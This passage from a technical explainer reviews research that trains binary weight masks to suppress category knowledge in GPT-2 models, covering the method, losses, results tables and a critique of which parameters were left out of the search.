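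Earlier masks often did the opposite, keeping the weights a task needs and removing the rest. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained masks of this kind and then inverted them to see what a network loses without those weights. One of their networks had learned to compute both a + b and c + d. Without the weights for a + b, its accuracy fell to 2% on that sum and stayed at 100% on the other, so the network had evidently learned addition twice. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, looked for weights in BERT that suffice for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, searched for neurons instead, in an LSTM, an older type of network. Changing about five of its 1,300 neurons switched a verb between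 singular and plural in 89% of cases.

### Building the target and control sets

The target set holds the knowledge to remove. Bayazit and colleagues start from a word in WordNet, such as "representation", and follow its links at random for up to three steps, towards both broader and narrower categories. They keep only triplets with a single-token object and allow each subject only one object. They also limit how many triplets share an object, because otherwise the mask could succeed by suppressing one common word.

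Seven sets came from WordNet, each with 11 to 19 triplets. Three more came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that includes other relations, as in "A fruit can be eaten".

A control set of triplets comes from the same database and includes sentences such as "A casserole is a dish". The researchers leave out every triplet that shares a subject or object with any target set, so that training on the control set does not reinforce what the mask should suppress. A second control set is ordinary Wikipedia text in 512-token chunks.

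Leaving out shared words means the control set can miss side effects on related knowledge. For example, "An indicator is a type of signal" is in one of the target sets, so the control set contains no other kinds of signal. A mask that weakened everything GPT-2 associates with signals would therefore look just as precise as one that removed only this triplet. Side effects seem most likely among a category's neighbours, because these may help to produce it.

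The researchers measure side effects on control triplets and text that they held back from training. The target sets are too small to divide, so the main suppression results come from the same sentences used to train the mask.

### From a trainable score to a zero or a one

GPT-2 small has about 42.5 million weights that the mask may remove, so there are $2^{42.5\text{ million}}$ possible masks and no way to try them all. Gradient descent can search efficiently, but it needs quantities that change smoothly, and a weight is either removed or not. The solution is to give each weight $i$ a trainable number $l_i$ and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

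$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, $U_1$ and $U_2$, for each weight at each training step. If the score is above 0.5, the weight belongs to the subnetwork that the experimenter removes. Suppose $l_i = 2$ and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. With $U_1 = 0.3$ and $U_2 = 0.6$, the score is 0.76, and the weight is removed. With $U_1 = 0.01$ and $U_2 = 0.7$, the score is 0.36, and the weight stays. The chance of removal is $\sigma(l_i)$, which is 88% here. Training therefore tries out many combinations of weights, while each $l_i$ gradually moves towards a value that makes removal either very likely or very unlikely.

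The type of random score used here is called both *Concrete* and *Gumbel-Softmax*. As *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains, a low temperature pushes the samples towards zeros and ones, and a very high one makes them all alike. In this method, the temperature affects only the gradients. It can't change which weights a given draw removes, because dividing by $\tau$ never moves a score across 0.5.

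The next formula converts the score into a strict zero or one:

$$m_i = \left[\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i\right]_{\text{detach}} + s_i$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5}$ equals 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When the model runs, the two copies of $s_i$ cancel and leave exactly 0 or 1. When the optimiser computes gradients, it treats the bracket as a constant, so it adjusts $l_i$ as if the mask were the smooth score. This is called a straight-through estimator, and Bayazit and colleagues took this version from Csordás and colleagues.

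Csordás and colleagues require every mask value to be exactly zero or one, because values in between could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. A binary mask can only keep or delete each trained weight. Deleting weights can still produce new behaviour, though, because many parts of a network partly cancel one another's effects.

A mask value of $m_i = 1$ marks a weight for removal. The remaining model multiplies each weight by $\tilde{m}_i = 1 - m_i$, which sets the subnetwork's weights to zero. The original weights $\theta$ do not change during training.

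### The four losses

Each loss is a number that the optimiser tries to make small. Three of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The suppression loss compares the remaining model's probabilities for the missing word, $q = f(x, \tilde{m} \odot \theta)$, with a uniform distribution $p_u$ over all $V$ words in the vocabulary:

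$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = D_{\text{KL}}(p_u \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} \frac{1}{V}\log\frac{1/V}{q_v}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the language with only the words red, green and blue, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.51. The loss is zero when each word has a probability of one third. Swapping the probabilities of red and green leaves the loss at 0.51, so replacing the right answer with an equally confident wrong one doesn't reduce the loss.

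This formula does not include the right answer. The loss rewards uncertainty, which usually makes the right word less likely. But a mask could in principle flatten the model's predictions after "A message is a type of" and still leave "communication" as the most likely word.

The maintenance loss compares the remaining model with the intact one, whose probabilities are $p = f(x, \theta)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

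If the intact model gives red, green and blue probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the remaining model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.12. The researchers compute this loss separately for the control triplets and the ordinary text. Minimising it preserves the model's original behaviour, including its mistakes. De Cao and colleagues had used a similar penalty to protect their LSTM's other predictions.

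The sparsity loss is the average chance of removal over all the weights that the mask covers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\theta|}\sigma(l_i)$$

It pushes every weight towards staying in the model, so a weight should end up in the subnetwork only if removing it helps suppression enough to outweigh this pressure. The complete objective is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplets}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

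The two middle terms are the maintenance losses for the control triplets and the ordinary text. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 1.5 and both maintenance weights to 1. The sparsity weight $\lambda_4$ starts at 2 and rises to 3 over the second half of training.

The weights given to the losses strongly affect the outcome. In a small trial with two target sets and one random seed, Bayazit and colleagues gave one loss a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. When the suppression loss had the higher weight, perplexity on the target triplets rose by 12,516 on average. It rose by 81 when the loss for the control triplets had the higher weight, and by 17 when the loss for ordinary text did. The amount of suppression therefore partly reflects the experimenter's choice of weights, and is a poor measure of how concentrated the knowledge is.

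### Training and choosing a checkpoint

Training runs for 40,000 steps on GPT-2 small. Each step uses the whole target set, along with 250 control triplets and ten chunks of text. Every weight starts with a removal chance of 0.45. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as starting with an empty subnetwork. That is true if the scores have no noise, because 0.45 is below the threshold, but with the noise in the formula, the first step would remove about 45% of the weights.

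The losses conflict, so the balance between them shifts during training. The researchers save checkpoints and choose one by how much it changes perplexity. They begin with strict limits on side effects and loosen them if no checkpoint qualifies.

| Round | Target perplexity must rise by at least | Control triplets may rise by at most | Ordinary text may rise by at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35 | 5 | 1 |
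| 2 | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 15 | 4 |

If no checkpoint passes any round, they use the last one. Every mask that passes has, by definition, raised target perplexity and spared the controls, so the average side effect is less informative than it looks. The variation in suppression between runs is more informative, because the selection rule sets a minimum for suppression but no maximum.

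### Results on GPT-2 small

Across the seven WordNet sets, with three random seeds each, the masks left 98.6% of the maskable weights in place. Average perplexity on the target triplets rose by 590.9, from 162.4. It fell by 0.2 on the control triplets and rose by 0.5 on ordinary text.

For comparison, the researchers removed random weights, taking the same share from each module as the trained mask did. This raised perplexity by only 24.3 on the target knowledge, 14.6 on the control triplets and 2.2 on ordinary text. The trained masks suppressed far more of the target knowledge and did less damage elsewhere.

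The average hides large differences between target sets. The last column of the table below shows what share of its original probability the right word typically kept, calculated from the average change in log-probability.

| Target set | Sparsity | Rise in target perplexity, average and range over seeds | Rise with random masks | Change on control triplets | Probability kept by the right word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
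| Building | 98.4% | 62.3 (13.2 to 114.1) | 5.8 | −2.0 | 50% |
| Communication | 99.2% | 104.8 (61.1 to 165.9) | 5.0 | −1.2 | 50% |
| Change | 98.4% | 567.2 (38.7 to 1,405.6) | 33.9 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Statement | 98.2% | 152.5 (53.5 to 248.7) | 15.6 | −0.5 | 55% |
| Location | 99.0% | 810.5 (469.2 to 1,200.7) | 18.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Representation | 98.1% | 221.8 (115.5 to 334.4) | 48.8 | 2.9 | 50% |
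| Magnitude | 99.0% | 2,216.9 (1,730.7 to 2,665.1) | 41.9 | −1.8 | 12% |

The "magnitude" set alone accounts for more than half of the total rise. Without it, the average would be about 320. The median of all seven sets is 222. Results vary almost as much between seeds as between subjects. For the "change" set, one seed gave a rise of 38.7 and another gave 1,405.6, with the same triplets, losses and model. The lowest result for "building", a rise of 13.2, is below the minimum in every round of the selection rule, so it presumably comes from a run in which no checkpoint qualified.

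Perplexity also makes the suppression look more complete than it is. For four of the seven sets, the right word kept about half of its original probability. The effect is clear and specific, since random masks lowered that probability by only about a tenth. But it falls well short of erasing the triplets, or of the uniform distribution that the suppression loss is meant to produce.

The masks lowered the right word's rank among all possible words by 321 places on average, so they usually did more than flatten the predictions. In one run on the "change" set, however, the average drop was only 0.4 places, and in one run on the "statement" set it was 1.6. In those two runs, the model became less confident, but the right words kept about the same rank on average.

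The three ConceptNet sets gave comparable results. With 99.1% of the weights left in place, perplexity rose by 636.4 from a baseline of 429.0 on the target triplets and by 2.8 from 172.3 on the control triplets. So the method is not limited to IsA triplets, but there are too few sets to show whether categories are easier or harder to suppress than other knowledge.

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether suppression depended on removing one precise combination of weights. They deleted further weights at random, 0.5% at a time, and the model did not regain the target knowledge when the extra deletions were small. This makes it less likely that the suppression came from effects that happened to cancel out. It does not establish that the removed weights stored the knowledge, because if they were only needed to retrieve it, deleting more weights would rarely restore retrieval either.

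Random masks are a fairly easy comparison to beat because they aren't trained. Cao and colleagues used a harder one, training masks on copies of BERT with random weights. On a grammatical analysis task, masks scored 87 in the trained model, 54 when the blocks had random weights but the embeddings were intact, and 40 when everything was random. Some of this performance came from a small classifier trained with each mask. An equivalent test for suppression would train a mask with the same losses but restrict it to a random subset of the weights. If that worked as well, the weights in the original mask would look much less special, as the heads in Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment did.

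### How many weights the mask removes

The masks cover the attention and feed-forward matrices in the upper six of GPT-2 small's twelve blocks, so the number of maskable weights is

$$6 \times (4 \times 768^2 + 2 \times 768 \times 3{,}072) = 42{,}467{,}328$$

A sparsity of 98.6% means that the mask removes 1.4% of the weights it covers, or about 595,000. That is roughly 0.5% of the whole model, but the localisation is less precise than this sounds because those weights are removed for only 11 to 19 triplets, which is between 31,000 and 54,000 weights per triplet if divided evenly.

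These triplets contain very little information by comparison. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 16 bits, so the answers to 19 triplets would fit into about 300 bits. There is no reason to expect a network to store facts so compactly, and the associative matrices in Nichani and colleagues' analysis spread every fact over all their entries. Still, the subnetwork is far larger than the knowledge it is supposed to hold, so many of its weights may serve other purposes or contribute only slightly.

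The optimiser also has about $2^{4.5\text{ million}}$ ways to choose 595,000 weights out of 42.5 million. With so many options, it may find a set that interrupts the route to a few answers even if the knowledge is spread widely over the model. The mask's small size alone is therefore weak evidence that the chosen weights store the knowledge. The stronger part of the result is that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on thousands of similar sentences.

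### What happens without each loss

To see what each loss contributes, Bayazit and colleagues removed them one at a time, using three WordNet sets and two seeds.

| Training objective | Sparsity | Change on target triplets | Change on control triplets | Change on ordinary text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four losses | 98.6% | 378.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| No suppression | 99.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
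| No protection for ordinary text | 99.2% | 259.8 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| No protection for control triplets | 99.8% | 21,141.1 | 1,697.5 | 0.2 |

Without the suppression loss, the masks slightly improved the model's predictions on both kinds of triplet, so pruning alone doesn't produce the effect. The researchers did not test removing the sparsity loss, because without it the search stays at its initial sparsity.

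In the last row, the mask was trained with no control triplets to protect. It removed only 0.2% of the weights, about 85,000, but raised target perplexity by more than 21,000. It also made the model far worse at the control triplets, apparently because it disrupted short statements of this form in general. The model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text hardly changed, so someone who checked only that text would have concluded that the mask was extremely precise.

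The claim of specificity depends heavily on the choice of control set, because the training objective doesn't penalise damage to knowledge that the controls don't represent. That includes closely related triplets, since the researchers excluded from the controls everything that shares a subject or object with the targets.

Another variant, closer to the earlier masks, trained the subnetwork to give the right answers on its own instead of training the remaining model to fail. This subnetwork contained only 0.2% of the weights. Removing those weights from the full model raised target perplexity by 154.0, but it also raised perplexity on the control triplets by 83.5. Weights that can produce certain answers on their own may therefore also affect other answers in the full model. Combining this loss with the other four protected the control triplets again, but the subnetwork grew to 4.3% of the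 weights.

### Neurons and new phrasings

A neuron mask keeps or removes all the weights in a matrix that receive input from the same neuron, which can be hundreds or thousands of weights at once. On WordNet, these masks raised target perplexity by 715.9, somewhat more than the weight masks did. But they removed 4.7% of the maskable parameters, compared with 1.4% for the weight masks, and raised perplexity on the control triplets by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for random neurons. On ConceptNet, perplexity rose by 22,422 on the targets and 71.9 on the controls.

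Bayazit and colleagues suggest that each neuron helps represent several things, so removing a neuron to erase one of them erases others too. Masking individual weights would then allow a finer separation. This is consistent with the difficulty Chen and colleagues had in erasing a fact through its neurons without harming other answers. Another, simpler explanation is that a weight mask has far more independent settings, so it can be fitted more closely to both the target and control sets.

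The main results use only one phrasing of each triplet, the one easiest for GPT-2 to predict, so the researchers also tested three of the masks on 20 other phrasings not used in training. Target perplexity rose by 492.4 for communication, 684.9 for location and 916.4 for representation. Perplexity on the control triplets rose by 3.0 for one mask and fell for the other two. The researchers conclude that the suppression extends to new phrasings.

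These increases are absolute, however, and GPT-2 small's perplexity on the triplets was already much higher in the new phrasings than in the training ones, averaging 3,231 before any masking. If that average is typical of the three sets, perplexity rose by only about a fifth, whereas the communication mask doubled it on the training phrasings. The result shows that the masks did more than block one exact string of words. It is weaker evidence that they removed the knowledge behind all the phrasings, because the model barely expressed that knowledge in the new phrasings even without a mask.

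### Larger GPT-2 models

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the experiment on three larger versions of GPT-2, using the communication, location and representation sets with two seeds. The figures below for GPT-2 small cover the same three sets with three seeds.

| Model | Sparsity | Target rise, trained mask | Target rise, random mask | Control rise, trained mask | Control rise, random mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
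| Small (124 million parameters) | 98.8% | 379 | 24.2 | 0.7 | 17.0 |
| Medium (345 million) | 96.4% | 256 | 32.1 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Large (774 million) | 98.2% | 5,780 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| XL (1.5 billion) | 99.3% | 537 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

The trained masks suppressed the target triplets far more than random masks did in every model, so the effect extends beyond GPT-2 small. It doesn't grow or shrink steadily with model size. The large figure for GPT-2 Large comes mainly from the representation set, where target perplexity rose by 3,042 with one seed and 23,685 with the other. In GPT-2 Medium, one of the two communication masks failed completely, lowering target perplexity by 2.5 instead of raising it.

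In the larger models, the trained masks no longer protected other knowledge better than random masks did. In GPT-2 small, they did much less harm to the control triplets than random masks. In GPT-2 Large the two did about equal harm, and in GPT-2 XL the random masks did less. The rise of 3.2 is still small, but a larger model can evidently lose 1% of these weights at random with hardly any effect, so low side effects are easier to achieve.

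All of these are small, old models. Elhelo and colleagues have since adapted the method to newer models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using masks that remove whole attention heads and neurons instead of individual weights.

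## Leaving embeddings, biases and normalisation layers unmasked

When Bayazit and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the weights behind a set of triplets, they allowed masking in only 34% of the model's parameters. They excluded the lower six blocks, the embeddings (which double as the output head), the biases and the normalisation parameters, so the search could not find anything these parts contribute to a triplet.

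The researchers ran an experiment to decide how many blocks to mask. They say in a footnote that they left embeddings, biases and normalisation layers unmasked because earlier work had not found an advantage to masking them for general tasks, citing *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2020).

### What the cited study tested

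To adapt models to tasks more efficiently than by fine-tuning the weights, Zhao and colleagues trained a mask for each task that keeps the useful weights and deletes the rest. They tested this on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with eleven tasks such as labelling parts of speech and judging whether a review is positive. The masked models did about as well as fine-tuned ones. The researchers did not try to remove knowledge in any of the experiments.

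The study gives two reasons for leaving the embeddings unmasked, and neither comes from an experiment. The first is that masking them would take more memory, since embeddings make up 21% of BERT and every task needs its own stored mask. The second is that pretraining has already put the general meanings of words into the embeddings, so there is no need to select among them. The second reason makes sense when the goal is to use what the model knows. But because a word's category is part of its general meaning, it is also a reason to look in the embeddings for the knowledge that a message is a type of communication.

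Zhao and colleagues seem to have tested masking biases and normalisation parameters, because they write that they "did not observe a positive effect on performance", but they give no figures. Masking the matrices alone already allowed a choice among tens of millions of weights and nearly matched fine-tuning, so there was little left to gain. A parameter might also be necessary for recalling a fact even if it does nothing to improve a review classifier.

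Zhao and colleagues always masked the two layers at the top of the model that produce its answer. Those layers are much smaller than GPT-2's output head and do a different job, so the study doesn't support either masking the head or leaving it unmasked.

The evidence for the choice of blocks is better. For a given number of masked blocks, masking the top ones usually worked better than masking the bottom ones. Scores on a test of grammatical acceptability rose as the mask covered more blocks, while two other tasks changed little. The researchers masked ten of the twelve blocks in their main BERT experiments. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace cite this work in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) to support masking only the upper layers. They chose BERT's last six because that "seems to work well", and they also left the biases unmasked. These exclusions were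 an established habit by the time Bayazit and colleagues adopted them, but nobody had shown that they suit a search for knowledge.

### Reasons to leave these parts alone

The best reason to leave the embeddings unmasked is that masking them can delete a word altogether. GPT-2 uses the same row of numbers to read "communication" in a prompt and to score it as the next word. Suppose that row is (2, 1), and the final vector is (1, 1) after "A message is a type of" and (1, 0) after "The pilots lost radio". The word scores 3 in the first sentence and 2 in the second. Deleting the first entry of the row lowers these scores to 1 and 0, so the mask also affects a sentence that has nothing to do with categories.

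A search that included the embeddings could exploit this. The communication set has sixteen subjects. If each were a single token, deleting their rows would remove 12,288 numbers, compared with the roughly 340,000 weights that the trained masks remove for this set. The model would then lack the input that identifies each sentence's subject, and would probably predict the last word with less confidence. The control triplets could not reveal the problem, because they share no subjects or objects with the targets. Only the Wikipedia text could reveal it, and only where it contained the deleted words.

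Biases are a less likely place to find a fact. A bias adds the same amount whatever the input, so one that favours Paris does so for Japan as well as for France. Some biases have no effect at all. If $b$ is the bias that an attention head adds to every key, then

$$q_i \cdot (k_j + b) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot b$$

The last term is the same for every position $j$, so softmax cancels it. GPT-2 small has 9,216 of these key biases, a ninth of its biases, and deleting them would not change the model's output. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only BERT's biases and found that the key biases did not move.

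Other biases can affect which inputs a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron receives 3 for France and 1 for Japan, has a bias of −2, and outputs zero for anything negative. It is active only for France, but without the bias it would be active for both. Deleting a bias can therefore disrupt recall of a particular fact, even though the bias alone could not store it.

Even with the normalisation gains left unmasked, a mask over the weight matrices can make most of the deletions that masking the gains would allow. In GPT-2, each normalisation step feeds directly into the matrices of the next layer. Zeroing one gain and its bias before a feed-forward layer has exactly the same effect as zeroing one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which has 3,072 weights. Before an attention layer, the equivalent is zeroing 2,304 weights in $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The sparsity loss penalises these deletions more heavily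 when they are made in the matrices. The final normalisation is an exception because it feeds into the output head, which is also unmasked.

Such deletions are also blunt, since each one disconnects an entry of the vector from a whole layer, for every word in every text. Bayazit and colleagues removed these rows when they applied their neuron masks to $W_{\text{in}}$. The neuron masks, which also covered other matrices, harmed the control triplets more than the weight masks did.

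### Fragile weights

Deleting a few normalisation parameters can also wreck a model. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for entries of the vector whose normalisation gain and bias are both far from the average in many layers. BERT-base has two, and zeroing their gains and biases in all twelve layers changes only 48 numbers. The table gives perplexity on words the model must fill in, calculated from the study's losses.

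| Model | Parameters zeroed | Intact model | Random ones zeroed | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 48 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 93 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 242 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 1,010 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 2,570 |

This seems like a strong argument for leaving normalisation unmasked, but it applies poorly to GPT-2. In BERT, normalisation is the last step of each layer, so zeroing a gain and its bias removes that entry from the vector passed to later layers. GPT-2 normalises a copy of the vector before it enters a layer, so the entry remains in the residual stream.

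For this reason Kovaleva and colleagues ran a different test on GPT-2 Large, zeroing the output weights and biases that write to a given entry. Doing this for one entry made little difference, but doing it for six at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300. The weights in that test belong to the feed-forward matrices, which can be masked.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) found the same thing in newer models. Zeroing a few individual weights that earlier researchers had identified as critical raised perplexity 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B, and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. These weights, too, are in the feed-forward output matrices. Zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, so critical weights are hard to recognise by size alone.

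Fragility isn't a very good reason to exclude a part from masking, because the maintenance losses already penalise any deletion that damages ordinary text. It would also rule out masking $W_{\text{out}}$, and it doesn't apply to the embeddings. Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing the outlier entries in BERT's input embeddings did not significantly change performance.

### Reasons to search them

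Some knowledge of categories is visible in word vectors before any transformer block has processed them. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based only on the words that appear near it. They found that words close in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text, and proved that under certain assumptions this is enough to arrange the vectors by category, broad divisions first.

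A small example shows why. Take the words flower, tree, bird and fish, and suppose the strength of co-occurrence is 0.5 within a branch, 0.1 between plants and animals, and 1 for a word with itself:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by (1, 1, −1, −1), the pattern that separates plants from animals, gives the same pattern scaled by 1.3. For (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flowers from trees, the factor is 0.5. Word2vec gives more weight to patterns with larger factors, so the vectors differ more between plants and animals than between flowers and trees. Nava and Wyart found much the same arrangement in the output head of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

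They did not delete anything, so their results don't show that a model relies on this arrangement to complete "An owl is a kind of". Even if the vectors for "owl", "bird" and "animal" are close together, some part of the model still has to pick the broader word. But if the embeddings hold the grouping and the upper blocks only turn it into an answer, a mask confined to those blocks would locate the weights that produce the answer and miss the ones that store the grouping. This concern is more serious for knowledge of categories than for knowledge of capital cities, which depends less on a general arrangement of words. The masks that Cao and colleagues trained on BERT suggest a similar problem for grammar, since intact embeddings raised the masks' scores even when every block had random weights.

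The main evidence about biases is how much a model's behaviour changes when researchers train nothing else. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained only BERT-base's biases and a small classifier for each task, then tested the model on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

| What they trained, besides the classifier | Share of BERT-base | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 100% | 82.3 |
| Biases | 0.09% | 82.4 |
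| Random weights | 0.09% | 78.5 |
| Nothing | 0% | 62.1 |

They suggest that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge the model already has, which would make biases a good place to intervene even if they don't store the knowledge. They also cite Zhao and colleagues' remark as an example of how biases get overlooked, and call for more study of them. However, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods, training only the biases does significantly worse than full fine-tuning in models with more than a billion parameters.

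Normalisation parameters can be just as powerful. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the gains and biases of the normalisation layers in image-recognition networks, leaving all other weights at their random starting values. A 110-layer network learned to sort pictures into ten classes with 69.5% accuracy, and an 866-layer one reached 82%. Training an equal number of other parameters gave 56%.

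These experiments differ from masking because training can set a bias or gain to any value, while a mask can only keep or delete it. Still, Frankle and colleagues found that training pushed between a quarter and a half of the gains close to zero, so part of its effect was to switch features off, much as a mask does.

The small number of these parameters doesn't rule them out either. GPT-2 small's upper six blocks have about 60,000 biases and normalisation parameters. A mask could keep or delete each one, which gives far more binary choices than the 300 or so bits in the answers to the largest WordNet target set.

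### How the search region shapes the result

To decide how many blocks to mask, Bayazit and colleagues trained masks on the top quarter, half, three quarters and all of GPT-2 small's blocks. They used four target sets with two random seeds each. The last column gives the average number of checkpoints per run that met their limits on suppression and side effects.

| Blocks the mask could touch | Weights removed | Rise in target perplexity, average and range | Change on control triplets | Acceptable checkpoints |
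|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 3 | 170,000 (0.8%) | 1,185 (62 to 4,787) | 4.2 | 103.2 |
| Top 6 | 595,000 (1.4%) | 870 (39 to 2,665) | 0.4 | 104.1 |
| Top 9 | 1.7 million (2.7%) | 670 (−9 to 2,120) | −1.4 | 76.9 |
| All 12 | 3.7 million (4.4%) | 243 (−27 to 1,254) | 11.8 | 1.1 |

The masks suppressed the target knowledge on average in all four regions. The first search covered only the last three blocks, so its success doesn't show that the knowledge is stored there. Masking the top blocks would also be likely to suppress knowledge stored lower down, because information has to pass through the top blocks to reach the output. The choice of region therefore partly determines where the knowledge appears to be, and a search can't rule out storage in parts of the model it didn't cover.

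Bayazit and colleagues interpret the greater damage to control triplets in the last row as a sign that lower layers hold something essential for modelling knowledge. That may be true, but the result could also come from a poor search. A mask over all twelve blocks can leave the lower nine unchanged, so every mask in the first row was also available in the last. The sparsity loss is an average, so removing the same 170,000 weights adds a quarter as much to it when the mask covers four times as many weights. An ideal search would therefore reach a total loss at least as low with twelve blocks as with three. In practice, only about one checkpoint per run was acceptable, which suggests that the optimiser had trouble with the larger region.

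The downward trend in the averages is uncertain because each row covers only eight runs and the ranges overlap almost completely. With all twelve blocks available, one run raised target perplexity by 1,254, more than the average for the top three blocks, and another lowered it by 27. Bayazit and colleagues chose the upper half because it gave results similar to the top quarter and covered more of the model.

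Masking only the upper half leaves out layers that matter for at least one kind of memory. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces how Pythia models memorise passages word for word. The influence of this learning was spread across the model, but peaked in the lower layers and was concentrated in the feed-forward parts. Reciting a passage is different from completing "A message is a type of", so knowledge of categories may not follow the same pattern. If it does, a mask on the upper half would not show it.

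In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also leave out the input embeddings and normalisation layers when they choose weights to hold planted facts. However, they exclude the last two blocks instead of the first six, because they later train those two blocks to answer questions.

### Other architectures and how to test an exclusion

Some models, such as Llama, have no biases to exclude from masking. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, T5, an older Google model, has them only in the part of attention that handles relative positions. Llama's normalisation layers have gains but no biases, so zeroing a single gain has the same effect as zeroing the corresponding rows of the matrices that follow.

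In models with a separate output head, an experimenter can mask the input embeddings and the output head independently. Deleting a word's row in the input embeddings leaves the model able to output the word but unable to process it as input, and deleting its column in the output head does the reverse. A separate head also adds parameters that the usual search leaves out. If GPT-2 small had one, a mask on its upper six blocks would cover 26% of the parameters instead of 34%.

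The direct way to test an exclusion is to train a second mask, with the same losses, on only the excluded parameters. For the 60,000 biases and normalisation parameters in GPT-2 small's upper blocks, a fair comparison would be a mask trained on 60,000 randomly chosen matrix weights. If the bias and normalisation mask suppressed the targets and spared the controls, the exclusion would have missed parameters where intervention works. If it failed and the comparison mask succeeded, there would be good grounds for leaving those parameters out of a search for ways to suppress knowledge, though neither result would show where the knowledge is stored.

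Testing the embeddings would also require new control sentences that use the target words for other purposes. For "A message is a type of communication", these could be "She left a message on the answering machine" and "The pilots lost radio communication". If the masked model fails on these too, the mask has probably deleted the words. If it handles them normally but no longer completes the original sentence, the mask has separated a word from its category, and the search should include the embeddings.

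## What the position of the removed weights shows

Bayazit and colleagues trained masks on the upper six blocks of GPT-2 small, then examined which modules the removed weights came from. The weights that a search removes depend partly on how the search works, so finding most of them in attention would not be enough to show that the model keeps its categorical knowledge there.

### Where the masks fell

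A mask's density in a module is the share of the module's weights it removes. The masks were densest in the attention layers of blocks 7 and 12, the first and last blocks they could remove weights from. Bayazit and colleagues also compared the query, key and value matrices for three target sets with three random seeds each, and the masks were consistently densest in the value matrix, $W_V$. Head 10 in block 7 and heads 1 and 9 in block 12 also stood out.

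A mask can remove a larger percentage of attention weights than of feed-forward weights without removing more attention weights in total. GPT-2's feed-forward layers have twice as many weights as its attention layers, so a mask that removes 2% of a block's attention weights and 1% of its feed-forward weights removes about 47,000 from each.

The researchers found no row or column that a mask had completely removed, so no neuron lost all its connections. They suggest that the masks may not work by turning specific features off, and that this finding counters the view that interventions must act on whole neurons. But the training objective favours this pattern wherever the knowledge is stored. The sparsity loss penalises every deleted weight, and at a density of 1.4% a neuron with 768 output weights would lose about 11 of them. If those weights matter most for the target words, the neuron can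 lose much of its effect on those words while keeping nearly all its connections.

The pattern changed when the researchers masked neurons instead of individual weights. The masks were then dense in the second feed-forward matrices, $W_{\text{out}}$, as well as in attention. One possible reason is that a "neuron" means something different in each matrix. Masking one in $W_{\text{out}}$ removes the 768 output weights of a feed-forward neuron, which may be inactive on most text. Masking one in $W_{\text{in}}$ removes the 3,072 weights that take input from one entry of the residual stream, which carries information about every word. Masking a neuron in $W_{\text{out}}$ will therefore usually do less harm to other predictions, so the maintenance losses would steer the search toward $W_{\text{out}}$ even if the knowledge were spread evenly over both matrices.

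Both kinds of mask suppressed the same triplets in the same model, so a module's density depends partly on the unit the experimenter chooses to remove.

### Why a module can be dense without storing the knowledge

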